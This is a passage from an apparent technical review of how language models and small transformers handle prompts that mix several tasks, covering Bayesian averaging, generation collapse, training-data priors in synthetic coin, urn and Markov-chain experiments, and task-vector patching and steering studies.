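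The same problem affects the trend with model size. A model that gives every task equal weight and performs them all perfectly, except for squaring correctly only once in a thousand attempts, has a divergence of 1.15. If its squaring accuracy rises to 90 percent, the divergence falls to 0.02, although the task weights haven't changed. Larger models are better at arithmetic, which may explain some of their apparent improvement in calibration.

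Drori is right that a divergence of 1.5 doesn't support a claim of close calibration. The divergence is weaker evidence that the models weigh the tasks badly, because it could also come from mistakes on the tasks themselves.

### Generation collapse

Xiong and colleagues mention one limit on task superposition. After a model writes the first token of its answer, it tends to continue with only one of the tasks, which they call generation collapse.

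Both kinds of averaging predict that the model will keep to one task within a single answer. Before the model writes anything, "cent soixante-quatorze" may have a probability of 11 percent. Once it has written "cent", the French answer is the only one of the four that still fits, so nearly all the probability for the next token goes to "soixante". A per-example mixture allows the task to differ between lines, but the task shouldn't change halfway through a number.

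Evidence that the model settles on one task across successive answers would be much more informative. Suppose the addition prompt is perfectly balanced and the experimenter adds one of the model's French answers to it. The probability that the next answer is also French then rises from 25 percent to only about 26 percent under a per-example mixture, but to 90 percent under single-concept averaging.

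Drori interprets generation collapse in this second sense. He points out that a calibrated model whose answers go back into the prompt behaves like a Pólya urn, so it should keep roughly the original mixture of tasks instead of collapsing onto one. The mathematics is correct, but Xiong and colleagues describe collapse within a generation, after the first token. They discuss it as a limitation of current text generation methods, and report no experiment that feeds completed answers back and measures the next ones. The collapse they observed is therefore not evidence against a per-example mixture.

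Their concern is practical, since a user who wants all the answers gets only one. They point to superposed decoding, a method by Shen and colleagues that produces several continuations at once by feeding the model a blend of token embeddings. In *Reasoning in Superposition*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues train a model to accept such blends and output several tokens together. The trained model used about 40 percent fewer reasoning tokens. Because this ability comes from special training, it isn't evidence of how an ordinary pretrained model weighs the tasks in a mixed prompt.

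### Other studies of mixed prompts

Few other studies measure how a pretrained model divides its probability between tasks. In *Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare transformers with Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They vary how thoroughly the prompt mixes its tasks and whether it includes labels. They mainly examine how well each architecture handles the mixture, rather than whether its probabilities follow the mixing ratio.

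*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies task order and develops a theory of prompts that present several tasks one after another, a setup that resembles the block design. Xiong and colleagues shuffled the examples in their main experiment, so their results can't show whether a model detects a change of task.

Kirsanov and colleagues used prompts with one task at a time, but two of their results bear on mixed prompts. In one test, they consistently swapped the category names, so that the examples conflicted with what the names normally mean. They labeled joyful sentences "Anger", for example. The model's accuracy was low against both the swapped labels and the original ones, so it didn't settle reliably on either reading.

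The other result is that accuracy depended on which examples the researchers drew. With five examples in the prompt, it ranged from below 10 percent to about 60 percent. If mixed prompts are as sensitive to this choice, two prompts with the same mixing ratio could produce very different probabilities, and neither kind of averaging could explain the difference from the counts alone.

No one seems to have published a replication of the output-probability experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The largest model in the Qwen comparison had 14 billion parameters, and current models are much better at arithmetic and translation. Repeating the six-task test on them would avoid many of the wrong answers that make the original divergences hard to interpret.

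## Small transformers trained where the correct answer is known

Researchers can compare the predictions of small transformers trained on artificial sequences with exact Bayesian predictions, which they can't do for pretrained models. The experimenter writes a program that draws a task and generates a sequence from it, trains a network on the program's output, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible prediction after each token. Xie and colleagues' GINC dataset was also artificial, but they reported accuracy on it, whereas the experiments below mostly compare a network's predictions or losses with the exact Bayesian values.

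There is a built-in reason for the two to agree. Let $Q_B$ be the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution and $Q$ the network's. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the next token, then

$$\text{expected loss of } Q \;=\; \text{expected loss of } Q_B \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_B \,\|\, Q)\big].$$

Training can reduce the left-hand side only by shrinking the divergence on the right, so close agreement on ordinary training sequences mainly shows that the network was big enough and trained for long enough. But the expectation is over training sequences, so a prompt that the training program never produces contributes nothing to it. If every training sequence contains a single task, the program never produces most mixed prompts, and the loss hardly constrains how the network responds to them.

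### Two Bayesian answers to the same training data

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, build on a 2023 experiment by Raventós and colleagues. That experiment used linear regression, where a task is a list of weights that turns an input into a number. The training tasks were a fixed set of $D$ such lists, drawn once from a continuous distribution. Two different predictors are Bayesian in this situation:

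- The memorising predictor considers only the $D$ training tasks and averages over them by posterior probability.
- The generalising predictor considers every task that the continuous distribution could have produced, including tasks absent from training.

With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor. Above a certain number of tasks, called the task-diversity threshold, they behaved like the generalising predictor and could solve new regression problems. Raventós and colleagues described this as non-Bayesian because the memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalising predictor is also Bayesian, under a broader prior. Both descriptions are accurate because they assume different priors, so calling a network Bayesian predicts little about its behaviour unless the prior is specified.

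Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained networks on several families of functions together. In their most exact test, each regression task had ten weights. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were random. The network's errors nearly matched those of the exact Bayesian average at every prompt length. The researchers also solved for the weights implied by the network's predictions on 20 test inputs, and these matched the Bayesian weights.

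Panwar and colleagues conclude that a network need not recognise the family before solving the problem, because the Bayesian formula does both at once. The result is good evidence of averaging while the family is still uncertain. But each prompt contained only one function, so the uncertainty was always about which single hypothesis was true.

Wurgaft and colleagues asked what makes a network choose one predictor over the other. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on "Balls & Urns", where a sequence is a series of draws from one of $D$ urns. In all three, networks with many training tasks started out close to the generalising predictor, and at intermediate values of $D$ they later moved to the memorising one. To explain this, the researchers model training itself as Bayesian. After $S$ training steps, the log-odds of the memorising predictor are

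$$\gamma\, S^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(C_M^{\,\beta} - C_G^{\,\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks than the generalising predictor's. $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The memorising predictor has to store all the tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$. Early in training, the complexity term is larger, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The loss term grows with training and eventually exceeds the complexity term.

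With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the data, the weighted average of the two predictors closely matched the networks' outputs, giving an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. This is impressive for three parameters, but the result covers only sequences of the kind seen in training. Wurgaft and colleagues list other sequences, which would include mixed prompts, as a next step.

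### How much data a specialised predictor needs

Cagnetta and Christensen's model is the same as Balls & Urns, with topics instead of urns and words instead of balls. They derive from the data alone, without fitting any parameters, when a network should use each predictor.

As before, each document takes all its words from one of $D$ topics. The vocabulary has $K$ words, and each topic is drawn uniformly from all distributions over those words. The training corpus has $N$ documents of $T$ words each. Let $C_a$ be the number of times word $a$ appears among the first $t$ words of a document.

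The specialised predictor is the posterior-weighted sum over the $D$ known topics. Its weight on topic $z$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{a=1}^{K} p_z(a)^{C_a}.$$

The counts are exponents, so a small change in them can move nearly all the weight from one topic to another. This predictor is the same as the memorising predictor. Cagnetta and Christensen object to the term "memorising" because the predictor stores the topics rather than the individual training documents.

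The in-context predictor knows nothing about the training topics. It assumes that the document has an unknown topic, which could be any distribution over the vocabulary. Its prediction is the add-one rule,

$$P(\text{next word is } a) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K},$$

which is linear in the counts.

Consider a case with only two words, A and B, and two topics, each of which produces its own word 95 percent of the time. After 12 As and 8 Bs, one predictor gives A a probability of 95 percent, matching the earlier figure for single-concept averaging, and the other gives it 59 percent, matching the figure for the per-example mixture.

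Specialisation requires enough data to learn the topics. A short argument gives the amount:

1. If the documents are long enough to reveal their topics, each topic has about $N/D$ training documents, or $m = NT/D$ words.
2. A distribution over $K$ words has $K-1$ free probabilities. Estimating them from $m$ words adds about $(K-1)/(2m)$ to the loss of each prediction.
3. Substituting for $m$ gives an excess loss of

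$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen prove that, to leading order, the same formula gives the average loss of an ideal Bayesian learner that must infer the topics from the corpus. The number of training words, $NT$, must therefore be well above $DK$, roughly the number of probabilities to learn.

The in-context predictor needs an amount of data that does not depend on $D$. A linear map from $K$ counts to $K$ probabilities has $K^2$ parameters, so learning it adds about $K^2/(2NT)$ to the loss. The map becomes worth using once this cost is smaller than $G$, its average advantage over guessing all words equally. This happens at about

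$$N = \frac{K^2}{2TG}$$

documents. The in-context predictor comes first if the number of topics is well above $K/(2G)$, which is the task-diversity threshold for this model.

One of their experiments used 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words. For these values $G$ is about 0.23, so the threshold is about 70 topics. The in-context predictor should become useful at around 17 documents, and specialisation should begin at around 128 documents. Reducing the specialised predictor's excess loss to 0.01 would take about 6,200 documents.

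One-layer transformers followed these scales closely. When the researchers plotted loss on the training topics against $NT/(DK)$, the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided. Performance on new topics began to improve at the predicted amount of data, regardless of the number of topics. But once $NT$ passed $DK$, the networks became better on the training topics and worse on new ones.

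Among networks with a vocabulary of 64 words, one trained on 32 topics matched the specialised predictor on those topics, but on new topics it did worse than giving every word equal probability. Another, trained on 8,192 topics, followed the add-one rule on both its training topics and new ones.

The theory seems to conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with $D$, because $DK/T$ grows linearly. But Wurgaft and colleagues count training steps, with new sequences at every step, while Cagnetta and Christensen count the documents in a fixed corpus and tune the training for each corpus. A network may need disproportionately many steps to reach a solution that the data already support.

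### What this suggests about mixed prompts

Cagnetta and Christensen did not test documents that mix two topics, so the following step is an inference from their results.

If a document draws half its words from topic A and half from topic B, in random order, a network that uses the add-one rule should treat it like a document from a single new topic halfway between them. The researchers could have drawn such a topic, and the 8,192-topic network handled new topics as the rule predicts, so it should respond proportionally. A specialised network should instead put nearly all its weight on whichever of its topics best fits the counts. This will usually be A or B, but it could be a third topic that lies between them.

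If so, which response a network gives depends on its training data. Training on a few tasks with plenty of data for each should lead to winner-take-all responses, and training on many tasks with little data for each should lead to proportional ones. A partly specialised network might do something in between. If the weighted average of Wurgaft and colleagues also held for mixed prompts, a network with equal weight on the two predictors would give A's answer with a probability that rises gradually with the number of A examples, except for a jump in the middle. In the earlier example with 20 examples and 5 percent noise, that probability would go from about 25 percent with nine examples of A to about 75 percent with eleven.

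The add-one rule assumes that one topic generated the whole document, so it is not a per-example mixture, although the two can make the same predictions. It responds proportionally because its possible topics include blends. The Gaussian regression model of Zhang and colleagues behaved in the same way. A blend of two word topics is just another topic, but a blend of the capitals and first-letter tasks would be an odd task that chooses at random, on each line, which question to answer. It is unknown whether a language model has anything like that task among its hypotheses, and the value of $DK$ for ordinary text is also unknown. Blended hypotheses are therefore a possible cause of proportional responses in language models, but we can't conclude from this that they are the actual cause.

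### Two coins or any coin

Feder and Urbanke (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained two identical small transformers on sequences of coin tosses, with each sequence produced by a single coin. In one training set, each coin landed heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with the two rates equally likely. In the other, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

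Suppose a Bayesian knows that a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and that the two are equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the odds are $4^{\,2h-n}$ in favour of the 80 percent coin. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every bias is equally likely predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the first Bayesian gives the next toss an 80 percent chance of heads, and the second gives it 59 percent.

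On ordinary sequences, both networks had learned their priors. Over 256 tosses of a coin that lands heads 20 or 80 percent of the time, the two-coin network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the any-coin network's. The exact difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

The researchers then tested both networks on sequences that switched from the 20 percent coin to the 80 percent coin partway through, without any signal. The next table gives the regret after 256 tosses. Regret here means the extra loss, in bits, compared with someone who knows the current coin.

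| Test sequence | Two-coin network | Exact Bayes, two coins | Any-coin network | Exact Bayes, any coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tosses at 20%, then 192 at 80% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 128 tosses at 20%, then 128 at 80% | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.276 | 0.280 |
| 256 tosses at 40% | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In the first row's mixed prompt, one coin supplied a quarter of the tosses and the other three-quarters, and about 65 percent of all tosses were heads. The two-coin network's regret is tiny, so it predicted heads at very nearly 80 percent, as if the first coin had never appeared. The any-coin network's regret matches a prediction of about 65 percent. Both networks had the same architecture and test sequences, so the difference comes from their training priors.

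In the balanced case, the any-coin Bayesian gives heads a probability of about 50 percent, for a regret of 0.28 bits. The two-coin Bayesian usually becomes almost certain of one coin. Its regret is close to zero if that is the current coin and 1.2 bits if it is the old one. Its average regret of 0.569 bits therefore combines two very different outcomes, as in the fair-coin paradox. The network's average of 0.598 bits fits the same pattern, although an average alone cannot prove it.

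The networks matched exact Bayes less closely on these sequences than on ordinary ones. After 228 tosses of the balanced sequence, the two-coin network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than exact Bayes's, so its predictions had shifted away from the old coin sooner. A network can beat the Bayesian predictor here because that predictor is optimal only for the training distribution. Sequences with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails are extremely rare when every coin is strongly biased, so training includes few of them.

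Two coins with 20 percent noise are a very simple pair of tasks, but the result clearly shows that training on one concept at a time can produce either response to a mixture.

### Pooled families and a source that changes

Feder and Urbanke repeated the comparison with more complicated sources. In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of three families of Markov chains over 64 symbols, with no label identifying the family. The exact predictor weights each family's prediction by that family's posterior probability. After four symbols, the loss of four-layer transformers was only 0.005 bits higher than the exact predictor's in one training run and 0.003 bits higher in another. As in Panwar and colleagues' experiment, each sequence came from a single family, and the averaging is over which family that was.

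Another experiment changed the source in the middle of a sequence. Each symbol stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain with eight states. During training, the chains never changed within a sequence. In the test, the researchers replaced the transition probabilities of one or both chains after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor has no hypothesis that allows for a change, so it keeps combining old and new observations as if they came from the same chains. After 1,024 symbols, a quarter of the observations it uses still come from before the change.

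| Condition | Network's regret | Exact Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| One chain changes | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Both chains change | 0.416 | 0.417 |

In a Bayesian predictor, changing both chains should add exactly twice as much regret as changing one, on average. Feder and Urbanke predict 0.345 bits of added regret by doubling the network's own added regret when one chain changes, and they measure 0.350. This comparison tests whether the network treats the chains separately. Any predictor that treats them separately and alike would pass, even if it isn't Bayesian. The last row of the table tests Bayesian behaviour better because it compares the network with an independently calculated value.

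The network matched that value even though its training had never included a change. Here the response to mixed evidence is gradual, because a chain's transition probabilities can take any value and the estimate can settle between the old and new ones. This resembles the any-coin network, not the two-coin one.

A network trained on sequences that change partway through should learn to allow for such changes. Feder and Urbanke report that Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and other sequence models on sources that switch at hidden points, and compared them with Bayesian algorithms that infer where the switches occurred. The optimal predictor for such data resembles the learner described earlier that allows a 5 percent chance of a new task after every example. Sensitivity to example order can therefore also come from the training data.

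### Prompts that contain several datasets

All these networks learned from sequences that came from one source or switched from one source to another. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on contexts that each contained many tasks. Each context had 20 complete datasets of 50 examples, followed by the examples of a target task and a query. Each dataset had its own regression weights, drawn from a distribution shared across the context. Special tokens marked where each dataset began and which one was the target.

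The best prediction in this case is neither winner-take-all nor proportional. The other datasets show what sort of weights to expect, and the target's own examples then adjust that expectation. Take a simplified version with one weight per dataset. The 20 datasets have weights that average 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The target has a single example, with input 1 and output 2. A Bayesian that uses the datasets correctly estimates the target's weight as

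$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 4}{1 + 4} = 2.4,$$

where 1 and 4 are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the expectation and of the example. A learner that wrongly treats all 1,001 examples as one task would estimate almost exactly 4.

On linear regression, Zhu and colleagues' network came very close to a hierarchical Bayesian method that receives the same datasets and knows the form of the distribution. In a separate test on logistic regression with five target examples, they kept the target fixed and changed only the other datasets. The network's predictions stayed much closer to the correct calculation than to one that pools all the examples. It had learned to use the other tasks as background information instead of treating their examples as if they came from the target task.

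The ability depended on suitable training data. On a temperature-prediction problem, adding two related datasets improved the network's predictions when training covered the whole year. When training covered only the first half of the year and testing covered the second, adding them raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13 (lower is better, and this loss can be negative).

The experiment shows that a transformer can keep several tasks separate within one context and combine them in a Bayesian way. An ordinary mixed prompt gives the model much less help, because it interleaves examples of different tasks without markers and doesn't indicate which task the query belongs to.

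### One task per prompt in training, two in the test

Xiong and colleagues also trained a transformer from scratch to test whether task superposition needs mixed prompts in the training data. They used a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters and 12 layers. Each input was a string of eight different characters, and each of the eight tasks was to output the character at one particular position. Every training prompt used a single task and contained no errors.

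The first network then received prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, retrieving the second character and retrieving the sixth. When a prompt had equal numbers of both, the network gave each answer a probability of about 50 percent. As the mixing ratio changed, the probabilities changed roughly in proportion. A second network, trained on ten tasks that each add a number from 0 to 9 to the input, again with one task per prompt, behaved similarly on a mixture of "add 2" and "add 6".

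Single-concept averaging over the training tasks makes no prediction for mixed prompts. All eight characters are different, so a single example identifies its task with certainty. A mixed prompt therefore has zero probability under every task, which leaves the posterior undefined, as it was for the country prompt without noise.

Either of two assumptions restores a prediction. The first is that the network treats the tasks as slightly noisy. This is reasonable because no trained network gives its answers a probability of exactly 1, but it leads to a winner-take-all response. The second is that the network also gives a little prior probability to prompts that mix tasks.

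The two assumptions can be combined in a calculation, not in the paper, with only two tasks, A and B. A learner has prior odds of about a million to one in favour of a single noisy task over an error-free mixture of both, with all mixing ratios equally likely. The prompt has 12 examples of task A and 8 of task B.

| Assumed noise in a single task | Probability of A's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59% |
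| 1% | 59% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% |

A single task can explain this prompt only if eight examples are errors. With 1 percent noise, that is so unlikely that a mixture is a far better explanation, despite prior odds of a million to one against it. With 5 percent noise, eight errors are unlikely but still more probable than a mixture, so a single task is the better explanation. On prompts that contain only one task, all these learners behave almost as if mixtures were impossible.

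A Bayesian learner can therefore respond proportionally after training on clean tasks, provided that its hypotheses include mixtures. The training data contained no mixtures, so any prior probability for them must come from the architecture or the training method. This differs from the theory of Xie and colleagues, which requires the correct concept to be in the pretraining data.

The network may instead have learned to check which task each example fits and average the results, as Xiong and colleagues' hand-built transformer does. This explanation is simpler because it needs no prior over mixtures, but it leaves a puzzle. In that design, training on clean single-task prompts favours a large multiplier $\beta$, which would make the response to a mixed prompt steeper than proportional.

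As with the pretrained models, results for individual prompts would be needed to rule out a network that simply repeats the last example's task.

Feder and Urbanke's two-coin network also trained on one concept at a time, and a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time is like a task with 20 percent noise. That network gave nearly all its weight to the coin with more evidence, while Xiong and colleagues' network divided its probability. Noise may explain the difference, because noisy training sequences often contain conflicting evidence, which a network can learn to weigh. The two networks also differ in size and in the kind of task, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would be to repeat the character-retrieval training with a fifth of the answers taken from other positions. Prompts with conflicting examples would then be common in training, and the optimal response would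 be to strongly favour the leading task. If the network still followed the mixing ratio, something other than the training data would have to be the cause.

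## Internal representations when tasks are mixed

Output probabilities averaged over many prompts can't always show whether a network averages over tasks or repeats the last example's task. Several groups have therefore looked for representations of the task in a transformer's intermediate vectors.

### Extracting a task from a prompt

A transformer keeps a vector, its hidden state, at every token position. Each layer adds to this vector, and the final version at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. In 2023 Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that a single hidden state can replace a whole set of examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, used the following version of their method. (They are a different group from the one that studied Mamba.)

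1. Give the model several examples of one task, followed by an arbitrary query.
2. At one of the middle layers, copy the hidden state at the last token before the answer. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model a new query without any examples, and overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the task vector. Researchers call this patching.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check the answer.

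If the task vector came from prompts that pair countries with their capitals, the bare query "Austria →" should now produce "Vienna". Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so Li and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of queries.

Todd and colleagues developed function vectors at about the same time. These come from selected attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, who are not the group that trained concept tokens, select the heads like this:

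1. Run many correct prompts for a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "Peru" might stand next to "Cairo" and the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. In the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Keep the heads that consistently raise it most, which meant 20 to 70 heads depending on the model.

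The function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs. The researchers test it by adding a scaled copy to the hidden state of a prompt without examples, whereas patching a task vector replaces the hidden state.

### Task vectors from mixed prompts

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B for two sets of three tasks. In one set, the model copies the first of two items, copies the second, or adds them. In the other, it translates a two-digit number into French, German or Italian. They took vectors from prompts with a single task and from prompts that mixed tasks, and plotted them all in two dimensions.

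The single-task vectors formed the corners of a triangle. Vectors from prompts with equal numbers of examples from all three tasks lay near the middle, and vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between those tasks' corners. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model combines task vectors internally when a prompt mixes tasks.

The plot supports this less firmly than it might seem to, because it leaves out much of each vector. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 coordinates, and the researchers reduced them to two with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups. The plot omits any part of a vector that doesn't lie along those two directions, so a mixed prompt's vector could fall inside the triangle and still contain a great deal that none of the single-task vectors contain.

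A position near the centre of the triangle is also ambiguous. It could mean that all three tasks have equal weight, or that the vector carries no information about any of them. Yan and colleagues found the second case in their plots of pretrained models, where prompts for tasks outside the triangle also stayed near its centre. They could tell because they reported how much of each vector's variation the plane of the triangle accounted for, which was very little for these prompts. A plot of mixed prompts should include the same measurement. The two-task prompts are better evidence, since a vector without task information would not be expected to move away from the third corner.

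### Patching in a blend

Xiong and colleagues also built blends by hand. They took the vectors for two tasks, formed

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2,$$

and patched the result into prompts that contained only a query. They repeated this for 100 queries at each value of $\lambda$. The patched model gave probability to both tasks' answers, and the balance shifted from one to the other as $\lambda$ changed.

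The response to $\lambda$ was less linear than with real mixed prompts, and more of the probability went to irrelevant outputs. For German and Italian, the irrelevant outputs together received a large share, although the two correct answers were usually still the two most likely. The researchers say that blending is enough to produce task superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

We would expect some curvature from a simple readout. If the layers after the patch turned the vector into token scores linearly, before the final softmax, the first task's share would follow the same S-shaped curve as in the hand-built transformer with a multiplier, with $\lambda$ in place of $p$. The curve is steeper when each pure vector favors its own task more strongly. If a pure vector gives its own task 95 percent, a 60–40 blend gives the first task 64 percent; if it gives 99.9 percent, the same blend gives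 80 percent. A straight line would require the later layers to compensate, for instance by taking logarithms before the softmax, as the last block in Yan and colleagues' theoretical construction does.

The irrelevant output may have a different cause. Patching changes one position at one layer, whereas in a real prompt the later layers can still attend to the examples. Li and colleagues measured how much of the task is represented at that one position, using Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, adding examples to the prompt improved the resulting vector at about the same rate as it improved the model's ordinary accuracy. The other two tasks required counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The model also improved on these with more examples, but even with 32 examples the patched vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy.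 They also found that models spread the task over more positions when it requires keeping track of a changing state or chaining several steps.

In the same experiments, a simple linear classifier could identify a prompt's task from the hidden state at almost any token. But vectors that could transfer the task to a new prompt appeared at only a few tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. Finding information about the tasks in a hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it there, a distinction that a plot of hidden states can easily obscure. Xiong and colleagues' patching experiment matters because it shows that a blended vector can affect the answer. It doesn't show that a mixed prompt produces its answer through such a vector alone.

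### Four properties of a Bayesian hidden state

Nobody can say what the correct weights in the blend would be for Llama-3. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence for which they could calculate the correct weights: rolls of a biased six-sided die, noisy linear regression with six coefficients, and Markov chains with six states. In the main tests, each kind had three training tasks, such as three particular dice, and every sequence came from only one task.

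They define a task vector as the average hidden state over long sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. They then test their theorem's four assumptions about how the hidden state depends on the task and the current token.

- **P0:** in a long sequence, the task and the current token determine the hidden state almost completely.
- **P1:** it is then a plain sum of an average vector, the task vector and a vector for the current token.
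- **P2:** in a shorter sequence, a weighted blend of task vectors takes the place of the single one.
- **P3:** those weights equal the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

If the exact posterior over three dice is 70, 20 and 10 percent after a few rolls, P3 requires the hidden state to contain 0.7 of the first die's vector, 0.2 of the second's and 0.1 of the third's.

The next table gives the results for the first two properties at the end of the sequence. Each range covers the measured layers, and lower values are better.

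| Measure | Dice | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that task and token leave unexplained (P0) | 0.4–2.5% | 4.0–8.4% | 0.5–7.1% |
| Share of the explained variation that a plain sum misses (P1) | 0.3–1.3% | under 0.1–11.7% | under 0.1–51.2% |

The 51 percent is from the last layer of the Markov network, where the hidden state mostly encodes the next-token prediction, which depends jointly on the task and the current token. P2 also fails there. Blends of task vectors account for nearly all the variation in most layers, but for only 60 and 52 percent in the last two layers of that network. Yan and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the middle layers, where others had also found that task vectors work best.

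P3 is the property that matters for Bayesian averaging. In a middle layer of the Markov network, a regression on the measured weights explained 98 percent of the variation in the exact posterior. The task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at every position tested. When random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors, the regression explained 16 percent of the variation, and the top tasks matched at 72 percent of positions. A clustering method that did not use the task labels recovered the same vectors, so the result doesn't depend on labelling the tasks in advance.

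This is strong evidence that these networks represent something very close to a posterior. In a long sequence from one task, any sensible estimate ends up at the correct corner, so the early tokens are the real test. The match held there too.

### Steering, and the comparison with picking one task

To test whether the weights affect the output, the researchers replaced them. At each position, they removed the part of the hidden state that lay in the plane of the three task vectors and inserted a random blend of those vectors. They then compared the network's output with the prediction of a Bayesian using the blend's weights. Steering reduced the average KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. In regression, it reduced the typical error from 2.8 to 1.1.

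A network that only ever picked the most probable task might still look fairly Bayesian, because the posterior usually favours one task heavily. The researchers tested this alternative along with several deliberately wrong versions of the blend. These are the results for the Markov chains:

| What the researchers inserted | KL divergence from the intended blend |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 |
| The intended blend | 0.062 |
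| Only the task with the largest weight | 0.092 |
| The blend, with two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| The blend, with all three vectors in the wrong roles | 0.198 |

Picking one task does worse than blending, though not by much on average. The difference is clearest for even blends, where the exact predictions of a single task match poorly but the steered network's predictions are still good. The swapped vectors fail even though they span exactly the same plane as the correct ones, which shows that each corner represents its own task.

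The later layers of these networks can therefore turn a blend of tasks into a blend of predictions. But the researchers chose the blends, and P3 suggests that the earlier layers of these networks wouldn't produce such a blend from a sequence that mixes tasks.

If die A shows a six half the time, die B shows a one half the time, and every other face of either die has a probability of 10 percent, then each six multiplies the odds in favour of A by five and each roll of a one divides them by five. In 100 rolls, 60 from A and 40 from B, we expect about 34 sixes and 26 ones. The surplus of eight sixes gives odds of $5^8$, or 390,625 to 1, in favour of A. If the weights still followed the posterior, the hidden state would sit at A's corner, not 60 percent of the way along the line. In a network trained on single dice, the interior of the triangle represents uncertainty about which die is being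 rolled, and that uncertainty disappears as the rolls accumulate.

### New tasks lie outside the triangle

A network with broader training can also treat a mixture as a task it hasn't seen before. Yan and colleagues studied new tasks by varying the number of minor tasks in the training data. Three major tasks supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10 percent. Networks trained with few minor tasks recognised tasks they knew, while those trained with many learned to handle completely new ones using statistics of the sequence, such as how often each face had come up. This is the add-one rule that Cagnetta and Christensen's networks also learned.

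The new tasks need dimensions of their own partly because of geometry. Three task vectors that sum to zero span at most a plane, and two coordinates can't specify an arbitrary six-sided die, which has five free probabilities. The researchers prove a general version of this argument. It shows that hidden states for new tasks must leave the plane, but it doesn't determine the direction.

In the trained networks they left it almost at right angles. That alone is weak evidence that the separation is real, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Stronger evidence comes from suppressing each set of directions in turn. The table shows what percentage of its gain from the context the network lost in each case.

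| Network | Suppressed directions | Damage on major tasks | Damage on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Plane of the task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Directions for new tasks | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Plane of the task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Directions for new tasks | 2% | 99.6% |
| Regression | Plane of the task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Directions for new tasks | 3% | 85% |

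The amount of data per task determined which method a network used. When the researchers gave every minor task a constant share of the training data, the Markov networks still recognised known tasks with up to 256 minor tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen had reached the same conclusion from their formula.

A long sequence that mixes two dice could therefore produce a hidden state at a corner, if the network represents only one die; between two corners, if it represents a mixture of both; or outside the plane, if it represents the mixture as a new die. The last two would both give a proportional response, and discriminant analysis can't distinguish them because it discards the directions outside the plane.

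### A language without task vectors

The researchers also built a case in which task vectors fail. The hidden task was one of the 16,796 possible balanced strings of ten pairs of brackets. Its characters appeared in order, scattered among random digits, and the network had to predict the sequence.

P0 fails here. If it held, the full string and the last three brackets would nearly determine the hidden state, but almost all the variation remained unexplained at positions where a bracket has to match one from much earlier. The number of brackets still open was no better a predictor, leaving 58 to 84 percent unexplained. Only the complete sequence of brackets so far reduced this to about 3 percent. The network had memorised its position in the string, which no fixed vector per task could capture.

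The properties still held for Markov chains that depend on the last ten tokens, so longer memory alone doesn't cause the failure. The failure depends on whether a short summary of the past is enough. A short summary should be enough for a shuffled mixed prompt, since the counts of each task contain everything relevant. A prompt in which one task depends on where the previous one stopped might be more like the brackets.

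### Pretrained models and their personas

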